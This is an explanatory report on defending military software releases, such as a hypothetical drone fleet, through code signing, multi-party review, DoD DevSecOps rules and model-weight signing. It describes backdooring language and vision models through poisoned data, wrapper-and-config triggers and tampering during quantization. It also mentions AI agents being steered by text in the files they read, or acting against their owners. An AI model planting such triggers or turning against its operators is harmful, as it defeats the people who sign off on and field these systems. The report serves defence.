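# Multi-party authorization, code signing and roots of trust for military software releases

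## How military software is released and who could subvert it

Modern weapons run on software that armed forces keep changing for as long as the weapons are in service. A release is a fixed version of software, data or model weights that a responsible authority has approved for installation on operational systems. After a programmer edits the software, people and tools check the change, servers turn it into installable files, officials approve the result, it is signed with a guarded key, and the weapon's hardware checks the signature before running anything. Whoever controls these steps controls what every copy of the weapon does, because all copies take the same release.

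The US Department of Defense (DoD), also styled the Department of War since September 2025, has published its software release procedure in some detail. It counts more than 50 "software factories", organizations that write code and deliver it into operational use. For years, DoD programs delivered large batches of capability at long intervals. The principal challenge now, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Software Engineering for Continuous Delivery of Warfighting Capability* (2025), is to deliver small increments over many short cycles. Short cycles get fixes to the field sooner, but they also require more approvals and leave less time for each.

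An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose an army flies 2,000 identical armed drones, each of which depends on five kinds of file:

- a bootloader, the small program that runs first at power-on and loads everything else;
- flight firmware, the program that controls the motors, the sensors and the weapon;
- target-recognition weights, the learned numbers with which a neural network tells a tank from a truck;
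- mission-data files, such as maps, routes and boundaries the drone may not cross;
- ground-station software, which operators use to plan flights, send commands and load new files onto the drones.

No such fleet exists, but each kind of file is made by different people, changes at a different rate and can do harm in a different way.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if the approvers write down the hash of the flight firmware, and a drone computes the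 same hash from the file it receives, the drone has the file they approved. The weak point is the written-down hash, because an attacker who can swap the firmware on its way to the drone can usually swap a hash that travels with it.

A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private one (the signing key) secret and gives the public one to every device. A toy version of RSA, one of the standard methods, fits in a few lines. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, let the private key be 7, and suppose the firmware's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

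4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

That 16 is the signature. The drone, which holds only the public numbers, raises it to the 3rd power and divides by 33 again:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4.

The result matches the hash that the drone computed, so the drone accepts the file. If someone had altered the firmware so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would differ and the drone would reject the file. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key, 7. Real RSA uses a number of 600 digits or more in place of 33 and adds some formatting rules. The private key is normally kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without revealing the key.

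The drone still needs a way to verify whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder, usually with a purpose and an expiry date. For example, it might state that a key belongs to the flight-software office, which may use it to sign flight firmware until the end of 2027. The organization that signs certificates is called a certificate authority, and each drone leaves the factory with the authority's public key installed. When an update arrives, the drone uses that key to check the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the firmware. When the flight-software office changes its key in 2028, the authority can issue a new certificate, so nobody has to recall 2,000 aircraft. This arrangement also concentrates power, because anyone who controls the authority's key can certify their own key and sign firmware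 that the whole fleet will accept.

### From source change to installed release

The *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Activities & Tools Guidebook* (2025), from the Department of Defense, lists the steps in a set of tables and divides the life of software into ten phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deliver, deploy, operate, monitor and feedback. (DevSecOps is the practice of running development, security and operations as one team.) Suppose the drones hold altitude badly in strong wind, and an engineer has a fix for the flight firmware.

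In the plan phase, the team turns the complaint into a requirement and schedules the work. The engineer then writes the fix and commits it, recording it in the shared source code repository under their own name. Before the change reaches the main repository, a tool scans it for passwords and other sensitive content and blocks any change that contains them. Other tools check the code for known types of weakness. In the build phase, a server compiles the source into a program, checks the outside components for published vulnerabilities, and stores the resulting artifact (any file the pipeline produces) in an artifact repository. A packaging tool bundles the artifact with release notes, a checksum (a hash or similar value), and a digital signature.

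Mostly automated tests then check that the firmware meets its requirements and that the fix has broken nothing else. Penetration testers also attack it by hand. The go/no-go decision on release is based on the design documents, artifacts, test reports and security scans. If the release is approved, the artifact receives a release tag. The operations team then tests and accepts the delivered package, and a further review determines whether it goes to production.

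After that point, the DoD's description applies less closely to weapons. The deployment methods it covers at length are virtual machines, containers and serverless functions, which all run programs on servers. Ground-station software might be deployed this way, but flight firmware has to travel through the ground station into each aircraft. It runs there only if it passes secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next.

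Activities that the guidebook marks REQUIRED are "not negotiable". The program's mission owner and its authorizing official, who accepts the security risk on the government's behalf, may leave out those marked PREFERRED, which are aspirations for a maturing software factory.

| Phase | Activity | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Threat modeling: listing likely attacks and planning against them | PREFERRED |
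| Develop | Logging of code commits | REQUIRED |
| Develop | Code review | PREFERRED |
| Build | Packaging with checksum and digital signature | REQUIRED |
| Test | Manual security test, such as a penetration test | REQUIRED |
| Release | Go/no-go decision | REQUIRED |
| Deliver | Acceptance by the operations team | REQUIRED |
| Deploy | Automated checkout after installation | PREFERRED |
| Operate | Practice in rolling forward and rolling back | PREFERRED |
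| Monitor | Comparing the running configuration with the approved one | PREFERRED |

A program could therefore sign every package, log every commit, and hold every go/no-go meeting, yet still field code that only its author has read. A program that does adopt code review may count pair programming, in which two people write at one screen, as the review. The entry for the go/no-go decision does not list review comments as an input or specify how many people must agree to a go. Every rating in the table above is the same in version 2.2 (the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Activities and Tools*) and version 2.5, dated April 2025.

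A reference design, the DoD's template for one kind of software factory, may raise an activity's rating from PREFERRED to REQUIRED but may not lower it from REQUIRED to PREFERRED. However, a contract, a requirement or a reference design may also mark an activity "not applicable", so "not negotiable" slightly overstates the rule.

A DoD instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. It carries more authority than the guidebook because an instruction is policy. DoD policy is mandatory, while guidance offers recommendations and best practices, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction treats code from AI tools as "unverified input". A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical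 to security or safety. Developers must also explicitly review code for vulnerabilities, safety implications and subtle bugs before they integrate it. Harper quotes this last rule in connection with AI-generated code. If it applies only to such code, the altitude fix needs a reviewer when an AI tool wrote it, but the same fix written by a human engineer falls under the guidebook's softer rating.

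### Authenticity and behavior

A release process has to answer two questions. The authenticity question is whether the file on the drone is the one the approvers approved, and the behavior question is whether that file does only what its owners intended. People can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

Checking a signature establishes only that the software is authentic. Suppose an attacker intercepts the new flight firmware on its way to a forward base and changes a single byte. The hash changes, so the signature no longer matches and all 2,000 drones reject the file. But suppose the engineer who wrote the altitude fix also added four lines that shut down the motors on a certain date. The tests pass because nobody runs them with the clock set to that date. Officials approve the package, it is signed with the army's key, and the whole fleet accepts the four lines along with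 the fix because the signature is valid. A condition like this, a date or place that switches on behavior absent in testing, is a hidden trigger.

Relying on a signature for authenticity assumes that the key signs only what the approvers examined. A signature proves only that somebody or something with access to the key applied it to this exact file. The Department of Defense describes the release-phase signature as verifying that an artifact has passed its build, tests and security scans, but whether a signed file has passed them depends on how the pipeline is set up. If a server swaps the file just before signing, the new file gets a valid signature even though no approver has seen it.

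The behavior question is harder because testers must show that the drone does only what it should. A test can show that the drone holds altitude in wind. To show that it does nothing else, the testers would have to try every date, position, radio message and sensor reading, and there are far too many. Among the REQUIRED activities, static analysis, functional tests and penetration tests find faults in behavior, but they are designed mainly to detect known kinds of mistake and departures from the stated requirements. Someone who knows the tests could deliberately add code that shows up as neither. Code review and threat modeling are the activities in which a person asks what the code is for and who might want it to do something else, and the DoD rates both PREFERRED.

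### Who could subvert a release

Attackers on a release process differ most usefully in what they hold, because that determines which controls they must still get past.

An outsider with stolen credentials has a copied password, access token or login session, and can use it remotely to act under the victim's name with exactly the rights of the victim's account. The attacker may lack the physical card required for a further login, does not know the team's habits, and may be discovered if the account's owner notices unfamiliar activity. The commit log is of limited help in tracing the attacker because it records the victim's name.

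A malicious employee has a badge and a genuine account, so every identity check succeeds. The employee also knows what the tests cover and which colleagues review code carefully, and some employees have approval rights. In this case the commit log does identify the culprit, which may deter some people and will help to convict others, but only after the code has run. Both the malicious employee and the credential thief count as insiders because the pipeline receives valid commands from a valid account in either case.

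The third attacker is a compromised automated system, meaning a build server, script or AI agent that has legitimate access and acts against its owner's intent, whether because someone tampered with it or because it went wrong by itself. It holds standing credentials, often broad ones, and its use of them at any hour looks normal. Its position matters even more, because a build server turns source code, which people can read, into an artifact, which they mostly cannot. If it inserts the motor shutdown while compiling, the source stays clean and the commit log is accurate and complete, so a reviewer who reads every line of the source finds nothing.

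Such systems do much of the work in military pipelines. The Department of Defense describes each delivery as the product of a fully or partly automated process with minimal human intervention. Harper reports that, under the September 2026 instruction, the department's components should use AI to automate software development and must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Development teams remain fully accountable for AI-generated code. Accountability gives engineers a reason to be careful, but it has no effect on how a build server behaves. *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (Vance, 2026) describes a more relevant provision, which requires components to treat their build pipelines as critical infrastructure, with authorization, monitoring and protection in proportion to the mission at stake. The instruction covers national security systems as well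 as business software.

A single control rarely stops all three attackers. Requiring a physical card at login hampers a credential thief but not a malicious employee who has a card. Having a second person review the source code makes it harder for that employee to insert malicious code, but a compromised build server can alter the program after the review. Rebuilding the program on an independent machine can expose the server's tampering, but the rebuilt program will still contain any malicious code the employee got into the source.

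Insider sabotage of this kind has led to at least one well-documented conviction. Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), crediting Cleveland.com, identifies the company as Eaton Corporation. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, the sabotage began after a 2018 reorganization reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access. By August 4, 2019, Lu had planted code that crashed servers by starting new threads, the parallel tasks inside a program, without ending them properly. Lu also deleted colleagues' profile files and wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled Lu's account in its user directory. The kill switch was named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is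 Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

On September 9, 2019, the company placed Lu on leave and asked for the laptop back. The kill switch went off and affected thousands of users worldwide, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a jury convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers. That August, a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

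Lu attacked a company's office network, which is very different from a weapon, and the Justice Department did not say in its account whether anyone at the company reviewed or signed the code. The case is therefore poor evidence about any particular control, but good evidence about method. Lu's kill switch was a hidden trigger in the strict sense, because the code had no visible effect while Lu's user account was active, as it would have been during any ordinary test. The company removed some of Lu's access in 2018, which did not prevent the attack and may have supplied the motive. Someone who came across the function would have had a fair chance of asking what it was for, given its name.

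In the drone fleet, the same idea might be a few lines of flight firmware that ground every aircraft once a certain engineer's account disappears from a list the ground station distributes. Investigators would find the author through the required commit log, probably within days. Getting 2,000 drones back into the air would depend on whether the army had ever practiced returning to the previous version, which the DoD rates PREFERRED.

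## Listing everything that can change a weapon's behavior

A saboteur who wants to ground the drones when an engineer's account disappears from a list needs malicious code in the firmware and a later change to the list. The firmware has to go through the release process, but the list is a small data file that an administrator edits whenever somebody joins or leaves, and quite possibly nobody else ever looks at it. Many attacks need no malicious code, because firmware written in good faith already acts on dozens of files and messages. An armed force therefore has to start by listing everything that can change what the weapon does, since an attacker will look for the input that needs no approval.

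The US Air Force defines software very broadly for nuclear weapons. Paragraph 2.1.1 of its mandatory manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020), covers programs and any scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect how the weapon system operates. The definition also includes the logic in programmable chips and even chips with permanently fixed logic, because engineers develop these with many of the same techniques and they raise many of the same concerns. The manual applies only to nuclear weapon systems, but a drone program could adopt the same definition.

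### Code and configuration

Code is the most familiar entry in the inventory. It includes the bootloader, flight firmware and ground-station software, as well as the firmware that suppliers wrote for the drones' radio, camera and battery controller. A team can easily overlook supplier firmware because it arrives inside a purchased part.

Configuration files hold the settings that code reads. Suppose the flight firmware lands a drone when its battery falls below 14 volts, and the 14 comes from a settings file. If someone changes the 14 to 17, which is more than the 16.8 volts a full battery gives, every drone tries to land as soon as it takes off, even though the firmware is exactly what the approvers signed.

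An accident in July 2024 showed how much damage a file of this kind can do. CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can halt the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company changed Falcon's behavior. It tested new versions of the program automatically and by hand, installed them on its own computers, and then released them to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company sent files of detection rules, which the installed program reads, straight to customers after an automated check.

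The fault was introduced through the careful release process and triggered through the quick one. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), version 7.11 of the program, released in February 2024, introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that applied these rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Testers missed the mismatch, partly because their test rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never looked for a 21st value. The first four rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, did not use the field either.

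At 04:09 UTC on July 19, the company released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The checker passed both because it also assumed 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon read past the end of its list of 20 values, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

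In both reports, CrowdStrike stresses that the rules are configuration data, not code. That is true of the format, and it largely explains the outage, because the company had a lighter procedure for data. Under the Air Force's definition, the file would have counted as software. Microsoft's certification program had a similar gap. It tests each new Windows version of Falcon with the rule files current at the time, so it could not cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

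The lesson for the drones is to test each new settings file on the exact firmware version that will read it. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release and sends rules out in stages. Nobody attacked the company in July 2024, but an insider with permission to publish rules could have sent the same rule on purpose, and the checker would have passed it.

### Mission data and remote commands

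Mission data is harder to check than settings because a harmful file can be well formed. Each drone stores a list of map coordinates that marks the boundary outside which it may not attack. If someone moves one corner by three kilometers and a village falls inside the boundary, the file still describes a valid shape and the firmware still reads it correctly, so an automatic format check finds no error. Only a person, or a program with an independent map, can detect that the village is inside. Planners also change mission data far more often than engineers change firmware, sometimes just before a flight, which leaves little time for approval.

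Remote management commands leave even less to inspect, because an operator sends them at the moment of use and there is no file to approve beforehand. An attacker used such commands against Viasat, a US satellite company, on February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorized staff reach an internal network from outside. The attacker then moved through the trusted management network to the segment that staff used to run the satellite internet service, and sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and the modems could no longer join the network.

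From about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker. *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments* cites reports of significant disruption to Ukrainian military communications. In Germany, operators lost remote control of a fifth of the wind turbines run by Enercon, according to a Johns Hopkins paper cited by Aerospace America. The UK, the EU and the US attributed the attack to Russia.

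Viasat found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its firmware or used its normal update process. An independent researcher copied the flash memory of an attacked modem and a working one, and found the overwriting that Viasat had described (Reversemode, 2022). The working modem's firmware seemed to date from late 2017.

It is unclear whether the attack used a separate program to wipe the modems or only commands built into them, and the difference matters for code signing. SentinelOne, a security company, later analyzed AcidRain, a program that wipes modems and routers, and reported that Viasat had confirmed it was consistent with the attack, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. Viasat's own overview mentions only commands. If the commands loaded and started AcidRain, modems that refused unsigned programs would have blocked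 that part of the attack, but they would still have obeyed a built-in command to overwrite memory, because the firmware that carries it out is genuine.

The drone inventory therefore needs to list commands as well as files. The ground station might be able to erase a drone's storage, restore its factory settings or load a new mission. Reviewers can question each command while they are still reviewing the firmware that executes it. If nobody needs to erase 2,000 aircraft at once, the firmware can block all erasure in flight and require two operators to authorize it when a drone is on the ground.

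### Model weights and what a signature on them proves

The target-recognition weights are several million numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do. Until recently there was also no common way to sign them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing tool hashes every file in the model, including weights and configuration, and writes the hashes to a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025.

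A valid signature shows who signed the model and that no listed file has changed since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee that the model performs well or resists attack. A signature also does not cover anything that happened before the signing. An insider could alter a model between training and publication, so the paper recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Even signing the moment training ends does not protect against poisoned training data. CoSAI's earlier paper, *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, explains that carefully chosen training examples can plant a hidden trigger in the weights.

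CoSAI also proposes signing statements about a model, for example that it reached a certain score on a named test. The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may be false. The remedy is then to stop trusting the signer. That may be enough for a company choosing among suppliers, but an army would probably learn that the statement was false only after the weapon had misbehaved.

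Files outside the manifest are another gap. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen language and vision-language systems without changing the weights. They hid a marker in the wrapper, the script that passes inputs to the model and formats its answers, and put matching values in a separate settings file. The wrapper altered the model's answers only when the two matched, so an inspector who looked at either file alone would see little sign of the attack.

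A simpler version would work on the drones. The recognition network outputs a number for each object it detects, and a short text file lists what the numbers mean, such as 3 for a tank and 4 for an ambulance. If an attacker swaps those two lines, the signed weights stay the same, but the drone reports ambulances as tanks. A manifest that lists the text file exposes the swap, unless the attacker is the person who signs the manifest.

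The largest gap opens when engineers compress the model. A drone's small processor may not be able to run the network at full precision, so engineers quantize it, rounding each weight from, for example, 16 bits to 4. This creates a new file with a new hash, so the original signature does not apply to it. Someone can sign the compressed file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this signature proves only who made the file. A dishonest engineer could alter the weights while compressing them and then sign the result.

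A verifier can detect this by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, if honest repetition always gives the same file. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in a popular format and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression exactly. The missing details included how the compiler had rounded certain multiplications, which is enough to change the stored weights. An armed force that compresses its own models can record these details. When Liu and Tsai supplied them for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. A single compiler setting made the results identical on the two types of machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

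A verifier who cannot repeat the compression exactly has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small random edits to a language model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as honest variation. A few well-chosen edits did more harm, making the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the three statistical checks caught them. Exact repetition would have caught every edit, but it gives no protection when the original weights are malicious and the engineers compress them faithfully.

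Compression can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), even mild compression to 8 bits changed a chat model's wording for most prompts and the verdict on several percent of its answers. Image-recognition networks may be more or less sensitive, but testers still need to test the compressed file that the drone will run, because results for the original may not carry over.

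### Sorting the inventory by consequence

If every change to a map or menu color needed the same approval as a change to the weapon-release code, the army would either stop updating its drones or approve changes without reading them. The Air Force manual handles this problem by tracing Critical Signals. A Critical Signal is an action or message that deliberately helps to ready a nuclear weapon for use, such as the order to arm or release it, or that makes the weapon safe again. Software is "nuclear critical" if it can affect one of these signals or block a command to make the weapon safe.

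A component counts as affecting a signal if it is designed to interpret the signal's meaning, or if it can alter the signal in a dangerous way that the receiver cannot detect. In the manual's example, a component that converts an encrypted order from one digital form to another does not count, because it cannot read the order or change it meaningfully.

Attachment 2 of the manual, added in 2022, applies this distinction to continuous delivery, the practice of sending out small updates as soon as they pass automated tests. Programs may not use it for nuclear critical software, because it would bypass the independent verification organization. That organization has separate management and funding from the developers, and for the most sensitive software it also looks for sabotage. Programs may deliver other software continuously if the design meets several conditions:

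- Critical software runs on a separate processor, or in memory that the operating system keeps strictly apart.
- Critical software takes no data or commands from continuously delivered software.
- Status information travels only outward from the critical software, over a physically one-way connection.
- Critical software sends that information automatically and never in answer to a request.
- Software outside the critical part cannot decrypt Critical Signals.

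The ban on requests exists because a request is also an input, and a malformed one could trigger a hidden fault in the critical software, much as a single rule did in Falcon. The verification organization reviews the design and the release process, and automated tests check the connections between the two parts on every release. The Air Force's safety office may still order a new verification of unchanged critical software once enough small changes have built up around it.

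These conditions limit what an attacker gains by taking over the ordinary build pipeline. A compromised build server could blank a maintenance screen or send it false readings, but nothing it produced could reach the arming circuit.

The table below applies the same idea to the drones. Their critical functions are firing the weapon, choosing its target and stopping when ordered to. "Full approval" means independent verification of the complete release, followed by approval from several people.

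| Item | Possible harm | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Loads unapproved software in place of everything else | Full approval |
| Weapon-control firmware | Fires without an order, or ignores an order to stop | Full approval |
| Other flight firmware | Crashes or grounds the fleet | Independent code review and flight tests if it runs on a separate processor; otherwise full approval |
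| Settings files | Same harm as the program that reads them | Same as for that program, plus a test on the installed version |
| Recognition weights, with their label list | Aims the weapon at an ambulance | Full approval, with tests on the compressed file |
| Attack boundaries | Puts a village inside the attack area | Two people, one using an independent map |
| Routes | Loses a drone or reveals its base | One planner, with limits that the firmware enforces |
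| Ground-station software that creates fire and stop orders | Sends a false order or blocks a real one | Full approval |
| Ground-station maintenance screens | Delays repairs | Ordinary continuous delivery |
| Commands that erase or reload drones | Disables the fleet within minutes | Two operators for each use, with a cap on the number of drones |

The table splits both the flight firmware and the ground-station software. If the weapon-control code shares a processor and memory with the code that steadies the drone in wind, the altitude fix needs full approval, because a fault in one could corrupt the other. If weapon control has its own processor, the fix could reach the fleet much sooner. The army has to make that choice when it designs the hardware, years before anyone writes the fix.

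### Where the separation breaks down

Unlike an arming circuit, which can work without data from a maintenance screen, the drone's weapon control needs data from the recognition network to find the target. If the army updates the network's weights continuously, it breaks the rule that critical software takes no input from continuously delivered software.

Requiring full approval for the weights, as in the table, follows the rule but slows every update. When the enemy repaints its vehicles or builds new decoys, the army will want new weights within days. Verification would also achieve less than it does for code. The manual calls for the verifiers to evaluate source code that is "intelligible and easily audited", and several million weights are neither. They can test the network and examine how the developers trained it, but they cannot read it line by line to check for a motor shutdown or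 its equivalent.

Another approach is to put a person between the network and the weapon. The manual's treatment of targeting data, which programs must protect as a Critical Signal, is a precedent. Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt from nuclear safety certification because an operator enters the targeting data into the weapon system, and so supplies the human intent. The operator's entry shows that a person meant to attack those coordinates, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because the planning software could have supplied the wrong ones.

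A drone operator who confirms each target faces the same difficulty. An operator who can see a tank clearly on the screen provides a real check, but one who sees a gray smudge labeled "tank, 97%" is mostly repeating the network's output, and the display software that drew the label becomes critical too.

The army could also place a small, fully approved guard program between the network and the weapon. The guard would accept only short messages in a fixed format, and would block firing outside the attack boundary or before an operator's order. This relaxes the manual's rule, because the guard takes input from the network, but it limits where and when bad weights can do harm. The guard can verify that a message came from the approved network, but not that the object is a tank. If it could identify tanks, the drone would not need the network. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore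 still influence what the drones hit, anywhere inside the boundary, once an operator has given the order.

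## Reviewing changes to the source code

Much of the drone inventory is text that people can read: program code, settings files, build scripts and label lists. The army's first chance to stop sabotage in these files is to have a second person read a change before it enters the shared source. The DoD rates this step only PREFERRED. Where a program adopts it, an attacker can still try to bypass the reviewer or write something the reviewer will not notice. Engineers have good defenses against bypassing the reviewer, but much weaker ones against sabotage that the reviewer misses.

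### Protected branches, signed commits and second reviews

Most software teams keep their source in Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. Each commit holds a snapshot of the files, the author's name and the hash of the commit before it, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing the hash of every later commit. A branch is a movable label that points to the newest commit in a line of work. Suppose the army builds its flight firmware from the commit that the branch "main" points to. An attacker who wants the firmware to include the four lines that shut down the motors has to move "main" to a commit that contains them.

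Git alone lets anyone with write access do this. Teams therefore add rules through a hosting service, such as GitHub or GitLab, which stores the shared copy. On a protected branch, the service moves the label only if the change meets certain conditions, such as passing the tests and getting a colleague's approval. An engineer then cannot push the four lines straight to main. The service can also block a "force push", which moves the label to a commit that does not build on the current one. An attacker could use one to drop a colleague's security fix from the branch.

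Signed commits help prevent users from submitting code under someone else's name. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the user's computer, so a malicious user can change them and push harmful code as somebody else, as *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) points out. The service can prevent this by accepting only commits signed with a key registered to the named author. This also stops a thief who has only a password. But a malicious employee can sign harmful code with their own key, and malware on an honest engineer's laptop may be able to use that engineer's key.

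*Army Development, Security, and Operations Platform Certification* (2024), a memo from the U.S. Army's chief information officer, requires certified development platforms to enforce commit signing, even for commits made in web-based editors. The memo does not specify who holds the key in that case. If the platform holds it and signs whatever a logged-in user types, the signature shows only that somebody had a valid login session. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Top.gg, a directory of bots for the chat service Discord. The attackers took over a contributor's GitHub account, probably with stolen cookies, and added a malicious commit through the website, apparently without ever having the contributor's own keys.

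Review by a second person is the only one of these controls aimed at an employee who acts under their own name. The Army memo does not require it for certification.

### Who counts as a reviewer

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a Linux Foundation project, has the most exact public rules for second review. In version 1.2, its *Source* requirements have four levels. A team reaches Level 1 by using version control, Level 2 by preserving the history and recording who changed what, and Level 3 by continuously enforcing its own rules. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged.

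The author can be one of the two, so only one other reviewer is needed. Their agreement covers only the final version of the change. Otherwise, an engineer could get the altitude fix approved and then add the four lines. The agreement also covers only one branch of one repository, so approval for an experimental branch does not normally carry over to the release branch. SLSA requires the hosting service to show reviewers exactly what would change in text files. For other files, such as images or compiled programs, it only recommends a display that people can understand.

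A robot's approval cannot count as one of the two that SLSA requires for a change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation that the organization has authorized to act in defined contexts, and whose identity and code no single party can influence. The organization may give a trusted robot a permanent exception to the review rule, which lets it merge changes that no two people have reviewed. SLSA's examples include programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates outside components. This exception is more dangerous than counting a robot's approval as one of the two would be, because an attacker who takes over an exempt robot needs no human approval.

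An AI agent is a poor fit for the definition of a trusted robot. Even if no one can change its code alone, anyone who can write a comment in a file the agent reads may be able to change what it does. The army would do better to grant exceptions to code review only to simple programs with one narrow task.

Code that an AI writes and a person uploads creates another gap. The uploader counts as one of the two trusted persons without having to prove that they have read the code. If an engineer uploads an agent's 600-line change unread and a colleague reviews and approves it, the change satisfies Level 4 even though only the colleague has read it. The army could close this gap by treating all agent-written code as a robot's upload, which would need two human reviewers.

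### Checking approvals outside the hosting service

These rules all depend on the hosting service and its administrators. Yelgundhalli and colleagues explain that on a typical service, anyone trusted to change a repository's rules can do so alone. An administrator can switch off the review rule, push unreviewed code and switch the rule back on. SLSA requires evidence that each rule applied continuously, but the hosting service produces that evidence, so an attacker who controls the service can forge it. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that hosted the source code of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and added two malicious commits under the names of two maintainers. Other contributors noticed the commits only because they did not understand the changes.

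Signing commits does not completely solve this problem, because Git does not sign branch labels. A hostile server can move main back to a commit from before a security fix, and every signature will still verify. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that the repository has no record of which commit was the last legitimate one.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues built gittuf, a free tool that moves the checks onto the developers' own computers. In the drone program it might work like this:

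1. The repository's owners sign a policy under which any change to main needs two of Alice, Bob and Carol. Changing the policy itself needs signatures from two of the three owners.
2. Bob reads the altitude fix and signs an approval. It names the branch, the commit the branch points to now, and the hash of the complete set of files as they will stand after the change.
3. Alice moves the branch and adds a signed entry to a log, in which each entry is chained to the one before by its hash.
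4. Every other developer's copy of gittuf downloads the log and checks each entry against the policy that applied at the time.

If Alice adds the four lines after Bob has signed, the files no longer match the hash in Bob's approval. Nobody can reuse an old approval to roll the branch back, because each approval records the branch's starting point. If the hosting service deletes Alice's entry, her computer still has a copy and detects the difference. A lone administrator cannot weaken the policy unnoticed, because everyone's computer checks for the owners' signatures.

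The hosting service may still accept a bad change, but the next honest developer's computer then detects it. To prevent damage, the army's build server should run the same check and refuse to compile any code that fails.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues compared the design with seven past attacks on source repositories, including those on PHP and Top.gg, and concluded, without re-running the attacks, that it would have protected against all of them. In their tests on two large projects, the tool added less than 4% to storage and took at most about 0.6 seconds on average to verify each push. It gives full protection only if every developer uses it, and it cannot stop a group of insiders large enough to meet the threshold. The Open Source Security Foundation has since moved it from its "sandbox" to its "incubating" stage, according to the foundation's *From Sandbox to Incubating*.

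Gittuf identifies both people and bots by their signing keys. If an owner adds a build bot's key to the list with Alice's and Bob's, the bot's approval counts as much as theirs. SLSA excludes bots by definition, but with gittuf the army has to exclude them by keeping their keys off the list.

### How often reviewers catch sabotage

These controls can guarantee that Bob approved exactly these files, but Bob may have read the four lines and seen nothing wrong. Experiments suggest that reviewers would often miss flaws this way. In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three well-known types. None of the developers found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. In a later experiment with 146 participants, prompting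 reviewers to look for a flaw helped, but many still missed it if the code did not resemble a familiar attack.

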